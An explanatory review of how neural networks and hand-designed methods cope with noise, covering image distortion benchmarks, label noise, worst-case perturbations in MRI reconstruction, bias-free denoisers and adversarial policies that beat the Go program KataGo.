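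Training directly on the distortions was again very effective. Li and colleagues trained one large model on 336,000 images with the six distortions, and its average accuracy on distorted images rose from about 57% to 88%. Its accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. They warn against treating this as a route to general robustness, because the model was trained on the same distortions used in the test.

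### Do networks make the same mistakes as people?

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on different images. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If a person and a network are each right 80% of the time, they should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

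On LAION-C, κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older and less accurate models. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human answers from 2021 in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* and found that people agree with each other about which images are hard more than any model agrees with people. People still often beat the models on strongly blurred images.

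The reanalysis shows a weakness of averaging over all levels of severity. In 11 of the 65 distorted conditions, people did not do significantly better than guessing. A model's advantage in those conditions may come from traces that people can't see, and it doesn't help much in predicting how the model would handle an ordinary foggy street.

When a person and a network make different mistakes, comparing their answers can reveal errors. But the difference also makes the network's failures harder to predict, because an image that looks easy to a person may be hard for the network.

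### Noisy speech and imperfect text

Speech researchers focused on ordinary noise long before image researchers did, because street noise, wind and background chatter are hard to avoid. Hendrycks and Dietterich described these problems as unsolved in 2019. They mention two partial remedies: convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns throughout a recording, and standardizing each recording's statistical properties. Background chatter is probably harder for a network to ignore than a steady hum because it is speech, just as the pasted patches in LAION-C contain pieces of real objects.

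Written prompts contain another kind of noise. A misspelling such as "recieve" leaves the meaning clear, and most common misspellings appear in the web text used to train language models. A wrong digit in a dose or a date is worse, because the prompt still looks correct but no longer contains the right value.

Studies from 2025 tested a milder disturbance, rewording a question without changing its meaning. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave language models paraphrased test questions. Among models with 16 to 150 billion weights, the more accurate ones tended to answer more consistently (correlation 0.79). Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, because a weak model can be consistently wrong.

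*SCORE* (2025) found that size alone doesn't predict robustness to paraphrase. Mistral Large, with 123 billion weights, varied in accuracy by 9.9 percentage points between versions of the MMLU-Pro test, while Llama-3.1 with 70 billion weights varied by 6.3. Only the largest Llama-3.1, with 405 billion, stayed within 5 points on every test. These models are much weaker than the leading ones of 2026, and robustness to paraphrase doesn't show how a model would handle missing or false information.

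Faulty tools give a language-model agent false information, as when GPT-5.6 Sol's route planner in NetHack treated an open door as a wall. The error was systematic rather than random, because the planner would have made it every time. Rerunning the tool doesn't help with such errors, but a second, independent source of information does.

### Wrong labels in the training data

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the true labels of training images with random ones. Standard networks still learned to reproduce nearly all the labels, even though there was no pattern to learn. On new images, they did no better than chance.

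Image-classification networks can fit random labels, which shows that they can memorise an entire training set. The same networks also generalise well when the labels are correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this remains a puzzle because classical theory would attribute a network's success on new images to its being too simple to memorise the old ones.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correct labels in the training data and added random ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised 91% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. With 10 random labels for every correct one, another network correctly classified 85% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

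The second experiment, unlike the first, left a pattern in the data. Suppose there are 101 images of a 7, one with its correct label and 100 with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. Each digit will appear about 10 times among the random labels, so with the correct label included, "7" appears about 11 times and every other label about 10 times. In the first experiment, all ten labels would have been about equally common.

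For m categories and α random labels per correct one, the average training loss for an image is

−[1 ÷ (1 + α)] log p(correct) − [α ÷ (m(1 + α))] Σ log p(k)

Here p is the probability that the network gives to a category, and the sum runs over all m categories. The first term favours the correct category. The second comes from the random labels and treats every category alike, so it makes the network less certain without favouring any particular wrong answer. With ten digits and 100 random labels for each correct one, the loss is lowest when the network gives the correct digit a probability of 11/101, or 10.9%, and each of the others 9.9%, so its top choice is still correct, though by a small margin.

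These figures are averages, and the random labels cancel out only if there are enough of them. Networks learn from small batches of images, and with 100 random labels for each correct one, a batch of 128 has only one or two labels that weren't assigned at random. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made training more robust, and that smaller adjustments to the weights worked better as noise increased.

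Noise also raises the number of correct labels a network needs. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one (about 22,000 labels in total), and about 10,000 when there were 50 (about 510,000 in total). A noisy data set can be useful if it is cheap to collect, but Rolnick and colleagues stress that correct labels are always better for the same amount of data.

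In most of their experiments, the same images appeared many times with different labels, which makes memorising harder because no single answer fits all the copies. To check whether this repetition affected the results, they ran a smaller experiment in which every wrongly labelled image was new, and the results were essentially the same.

Structured errors, which favour particular wrong labels, do not cancel out. If people label 60 of every 100 wolves as huskies, a network that learns the average will call wolves huskies, and more labels of the same kind will only make it more certain. If they mislabel 40, "wolf" is still the most common label, so the network's first choice can be right, although it will greatly overestimate the chance of a husky. Rolnick and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each correct one, where favouring certain wrong digits made little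 difference until one of them was almost as common as the correct digit.

Their errors depended on the category but not on the individual image. Real mistakes may be concentrated in particular situations. If people mislabel only 10% of wolves as huskies, but these include nearly all the wolves photographed in snow, then most wolves in snow are labeled "husky". The network can then learn to call wolves in snow huskies, even though the overall error rate is low.

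### Noisy observations during action

When a trained policy acts on noisy observations, an error can affect what happens next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. A walking robot that misestimates the angle of its leg may put its foot in the wrong place and then have to recover from an awkward position using readings that are also noisy.

In Jeen and colleagues' tests on simulated robots with noisy observations, the Quadruped agent without memory reached only 21% of the full-state agent's score, while the recurrent network reached 98%.

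A network with memory can average out independent errors across readings. When a robot's joints are moving, however, a simple average would lag behind their movement, so the network has to learn how much weight to give older readings.

Training doesn't always teach a policy with memory to combine its noisy readings well. Memory recovered only part of the performance lost to noise on Walker and none of it on Cheetah. In Cartpole, noise did little harm even to agents without memory. How much performance a policy loses therefore depends on how precisely the task has to be controlled and on whether the policy learns to combine its readings well.

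## Are hand-designed methods more robust to noise than networks?

Hand-designed methods are not generally more robust to noise than networks. In medical image reconstruction, networks did about as well or better when researchers searched for worst-case perturbations against both kinds of method. Before that, hand-designed methods had looked far more robust. But a network can fail badly at noise levels it wasn't trained on, and even a superhuman Go network loses to opponents trained to exploit it.

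### Reconstructing an image from too few measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner doesn't record pixels directly. It measures how strongly the image contains wave patterns of different widths and directions, and software calculates the image from these measurements. If x is the true image, A describes how the scanner measures it and e is noise, the measurements are

y = Ax + e

The scanner can shorten the scan by taking fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Many images then fit the same data, so the software needs another assumption to choose between them.

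Hand-designed methods assume that the true image is simple. Out of all images that match the measurements to within the noise level η, total-variation (TV) minimisation selects the one with the smallest sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while the noisier row 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1, 0.9 has 1.2, so TV minimisation selects the clean row and keeps its sharp edge. Sparsity methods describe the image as a sum of a few wavelets, which are small wave patterns of different sizes and positions. Describing noise usually takes many small wavelets, so this removes much of it. If the true image fits the assumption, theory guarantees an error of at most C × η for some constant C.

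A reconstruction network instead learns from example scans what images usually look like. It has no such guarantee.

### The case against networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and computed tomography. They searched for tiny changes to an image or its measurements that would most alter a network's reconstruction. Changes that were almost invisible in the original image caused severe errors in several networks' reconstructions, including some false structures that looked like real anatomy. The same changes had little or no effect on sparsity-based methods.

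Networks that passed one test often failed another. The researchers added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images to stand in for small details such as tumours. A network called Ell 50, trained only on images of ellipses, lost all the added symbols and words. Deep MRI reproduced them well without having been trained on such symbols, but it was one of the networks most affected by tiny changes. Three networks also got worse when they received more measurements than in training, whereas hand-designed methods normally improve with more measurements.

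These failures are real, but the comparison with sparsity methods was one-sided. The researchers tailored every tiny change to a network and never searched for changes that would harm the hand-designed methods.

### Searching for the worst case on both sides

In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) ran the same search against TV and more than 25 networks. The search requires calculating how the reconstruction changes when each measurement changes. Standard software does this for networks, but for TV they had to rewrite the solver's many steps as one long calculation.

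The table shows the average error as a percentage of the size of the true image. UNet makes a rough reconstruction and corrects it once with a network. ItNet alternates between network corrections and steps that adjust the image to fit the measurements.

| Images and noise | TV | UNet | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial ellipses, no noise | 0.44 | 2.94 | 1.45 |
| Artificial ellipses, 8% random noise | 5.52 | 3.72 | 2.50 |
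| Artificial ellipses, 8% worst-case noise | 20.72 | 20.41 | 18.98 |
| Knee scans, no added noise | 8.39 | 8.18 | 7.08 |
| Knee scans, 2.5% worst-case noise | 12.96 | 9.84 | 9.20 |

TV had an advantage in this test because the ellipses fit its assumption and the researchers tuned it to each noise level. It was nearly perfect without noise, but in the worst case it was no more robust than the networks.

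Genzel and colleagues describe the gap between random and worst-case noise as comparable for all methods. This is true in percentage points, since the 8% worst-case noise added about 15 points to TV's error and 16 to ItNet's. But it made TV's error 3.8 times as large and ItNet's 7.6 times as large, and it almost eliminated the clear lead the networks had under random noise.

Some gap between the errors caused by random and worst-case noise is normal for any method. Suppose a method takes 100 measurements and multiplies errors by 10 in one direction and leaves them unchanged in the other 99. Random noise of length 1 spreads over all 100 directions and produces an error of about √1.99 ≈ 1.4. Worst-case noise of the same length lies entirely in the direction that is multiplied by 10 and produces an error of 10.

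Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) made a similar comparison in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, using ten real knee scans and about a quarter of the usual measurements. They tested UNet, a leading network called VarNet, a sparsity method, and an untrained network fitted to one scan at a time. They searched for perturbations against each method separately.

Each of the four methods was vulnerable to perturbations designed for it. Those designed for UNet did little harm to the sparsity method, as Antun and colleagues would have predicted. But perturbations designed for the sparsity method damaged its reconstructions significantly and hardly affected UNet's. The original observation was therefore correct, but it didn't show that sparsity methods are more robust.

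### Where the studies still disagree

In the ellipse experiment, a perturbation designed for ItNet also affected TV, and both methods reconstructed the same false ellipses. The perturbation had apparently added evidence of ellipses to the measurements themselves, so the network was not simply malfunctioning. In the other two studies, by contrast, perturbations designed for networks had little effect on hand-designed methods.

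Training may explain part of the difference. Genzel and colleagues added random noise to their training measurements. When they trained ItNet on handwritten digits without this noise, its error grew explosively at about 15% worst-case noise, while the error of the version trained with noise did not. They suspect that the networks in the earlier study were trained without noise. Missing noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because Antun and colleagues say that one of those networks, AUTOMAP, was trained on noisy measurements and was still unstable.

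None of these searches is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so a method can look robust because the search got stuck. Darestani and colleagues refuse to rank their four methods for this reason. The small differences between TV and the networks on ellipses call for the same caution, but the finding that TV is vulnerable does not.

Scans that differ from the training data are a more common problem. Darestani and colleagues tried knee scans from another source, switched between knee and brain scans, and selected 100 especially hard-to-reconstruct scans. Every method got worse by a similar amount, and the best method usually stayed the best. The sparsity method got worse because people had tuned its settings on particular images. The result slightly overstates VarNet's robustness, since the researchers first had to correct a resolution mismatch by hand.

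VarNet also recovered small details best in 22 scans with real injuries or disease, and the sparsity method did worst. Networks may still be unsafe for diagnosis, though. In one scan from an MRI reconstruction competition, every network missed a torn meniscus that might have required surgery.

### Denoisers and unfamiliar noise levels

Denoising is the simplest kind of reconstruction, because the input is just the image plus noise. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, trained denoising networks on one range of noise levels and tested them on others. DnCNN, a well-known network, trained on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and did badly when the standard deviation was 90. Three other architectures had the same weakness.

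In these networks, each layer also adds constants, called biases, to its weighted sums and then sets negative results to zero. For any particular input y, the whole calculation reduces to

f(y) = A_y y + b_y

Here A_y is a table of weights and b_y is the combined effect of the constants. Within the training range, b_y was small and the weights produced nearly all of the output. Beyond that range, b_y grew rapidly and the output got much worse.

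Removing every additive constant and retraining fixed the problem. The retrained networks denoised well even when the noise was more than ten times stronger than any in training, and they performed no worse within the training range.

Without constants, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by the same number:

f(αy) = α f(y)

This holds because weighted sums scale with their inputs, and scaling by a positive number never changes which values are negative. Dividing every pixel of an image with noise of 90 by 9 gives a fainter image with noise of 10, which is within the training range. The network's output for the original is exactly 9 times its output for the fainter image, so if it can denoise the fainter image, it can denoise the original.

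A network with constants can learn a fixed rule such as "treat differences below 30 as noise", which stops working when the noise reaches 90. Without constants, a network can only measure differences relative to the rest of the image, so its threshold rises with the noise. Mohan and colleagues found that their networks averaged over larger areas as the noise increased and avoided averaging across edges. Wiener filtering, a hand-designed method from around 1950, also averages over larger areas in stronger noise, but it blurs fine detail.

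The scaling rule doesn't fully explain the success, because dividing by 9 also produces images with unusually low contrast, which the network isn't guaranteed to handle well. Mohan and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. The repair carried over from Gaussian to uniform noise, but in early tests it did not help networks with unfamiliar amounts of blur.

Hand-designed methods avoid this failure partly because someone adjusts them. In the reconstruction experiments, TV had the right setting for every noise level, while the repaired denoisers were not given the level.

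More recent work combines hand-designed methods with networks. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) removes the constants from a modern network and uses a fixed set of hand-designed filters as its first stage. Apart from one version of DnCNN, the other networks in its comparison either need a map of the noise level or are 15 to 39 times larger. The current leading denoisers it lists are all networks, so the main choice in denoising is now how much hand-designed structure to build into them.

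### How close is the nearest mistake?

A small disturbance usually reduces the quality of a reconstruction gradually, but it can change a classifier's label suddenly. Researchers therefore ask how far an image is from the boundary where the label changes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error rate in random noise gives a good estimate of this distance.

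Suppose the boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push the image across it. If each number in the image receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, that part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The distance to the nearest error is therefore

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate)

The function Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is about −2.33. At that error rate, with σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the nearest error is only 0.23 away.

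A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so typical noise at this level has a length of 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. The classifier gets 99% of such noisy images right, yet a perturbation about 170 times shorter can fool it. If every number matters equally, the attacker has to change each one by 0.0006, less than a fifth of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

This distance grows very slowly as the classifier's error rate in random noise falls. If the error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, the distance only doubles, to about 0.48. Measuring that improvement with random noise would take millions of samples.

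Real networks have curved boundaries, but the results for most of the images that Ford and colleagues tested were close to the prediction. In one case, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network mistake a photograph for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such mistake is at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and a search found one at 0.189.

They also use a theorem that assumes nothing about the classifier. If a classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy versions wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of those versions lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The same limit would apply to a hand-written classifier that gets 1% of them wrong. The theorem covers noisy images rather than clean ones, but it shows that such a classifier can't make some errors in random noise and still keep every error far from most of the noisy images.

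Training against either random noise or worst-case perturbations can therefore help with the other, but not dependably, as Geirhos and colleagues also found. In these experiments, training with random noise moderately improved worst-case robustness. Training on worst-case perturbations helped with noise and blur but cut accuracy on images with very low contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Low error on ordinary images offers much less protection against worst-case perturbations. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary and nearly unlimited training data. The network's ordinary mistakes were mostly difficult cases near the true boundary, but worst-case perturbations caused obvious mistakes almost everywhere. Allowing only perturbations that produced images natural to the task reduced these errors by 90%. Training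 with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, probably because it taught the network about some of the unnatural images an attacker would use.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

An opponent in a game can also search for a program's worst case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained networks to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The networks won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

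The attackers won by steering KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, although they were not especially good at Go themselves. In the best-known version, the cyclic attack, KataGo wrongly treats a group of stones that forms a closed loop as safe from capture. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

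KataGo is extremely strong on average but highly exploitable. Go has no chance or hidden information, so neither can explain its losses to the attack. A more likely cause is that self-play mostly produces positions that arise between two copies of the same strong player, and the attack leads to positions that self-play rarely produces.

Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including one that replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Cyclic attacks still worked against all three, so the weakness does not come from convolution alone.

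Go should be one of the easier domains in which to fix such a problem. Go programs play far better than people, and they can respond better to an attack without playing worse elsewhere. In image recognition, by contrast, greater worst-case robustness often reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

### Safer, or tested less?

A clear advantage of hand-designed reconstruction is that people can prove things about it, but the proofs can still allow large errors. On simple artificial signals that suited total variation (TV) minimization perfectly, worst-case noise of 2% caused an average error of 6.6%. On handwritten digits, which suit TV less well, its error was 15% without noise and 51% with 10% worst-case noise. The neural network ItNet had errors of 2.5% and 18% under the same two conditions.

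Robustness can also depend on a setting that someone has to choose. Tikhonov regularisation, an older hand-designed method, penalises large values in the reconstruction. Suppose a scanner measures a feature of size x as y = 0.01x. In the simplest form of the method, the estimate is

0.01y ÷ (0.01² + α)

With α = 0, this equals 100y, so a measurement error of 0.01 changes the result by 1, which is as large as the feature if x = 1. With α = 0.01, the same error changes the result by only 0.01, but the feature shrinks to about 1% of its true size. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) also finds that a weakly regularised reconstruction is very susceptible to worst-case noise.

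Hand-designed methods have also faced fewer attacks. Genzel and colleagues cite a count of more than 2,500 publications on worst-case perturbations, mostly about classification networks. Both teams that attacked hand-designed reconstruction had to do extra work to make it possible to search for such perturbations, and both found weaknesses. So the lack of known attacks on a hand-designed method is only weak evidence that it is safe.

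The kind of error matters as well as its size. Under worst-case noise, TV tends to blur fine detail and turn smooth slopes into steps, errors that a specialist may recognise. Networks still produce sharp images, which makes false structures harder to notice.

A robust reconstruction method doesn't protect a classifier that uses its output. Genzel and colleagues attached a digit classifier to TV and to several networks, then searched for perturbations that would change the final label. They succeeded in every case, although the reconstructed digits were easy for a person to read.

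There is even less evidence about hand-written game programs. Human.exe, the rule-based Generals.io program, lost to a network that had never trained against it. Human.exe was simply the weaker player, and the loss doesn't show how it would do against an equally strong opponent that knew its rules. Such an opponent could probably find a way to trigger the wrong plan, because Human.exe checks its plans in a fixed order. But a developer who found the faulty rule could rewrite it directly, whereas KataGo's developers have no single rule to correct.
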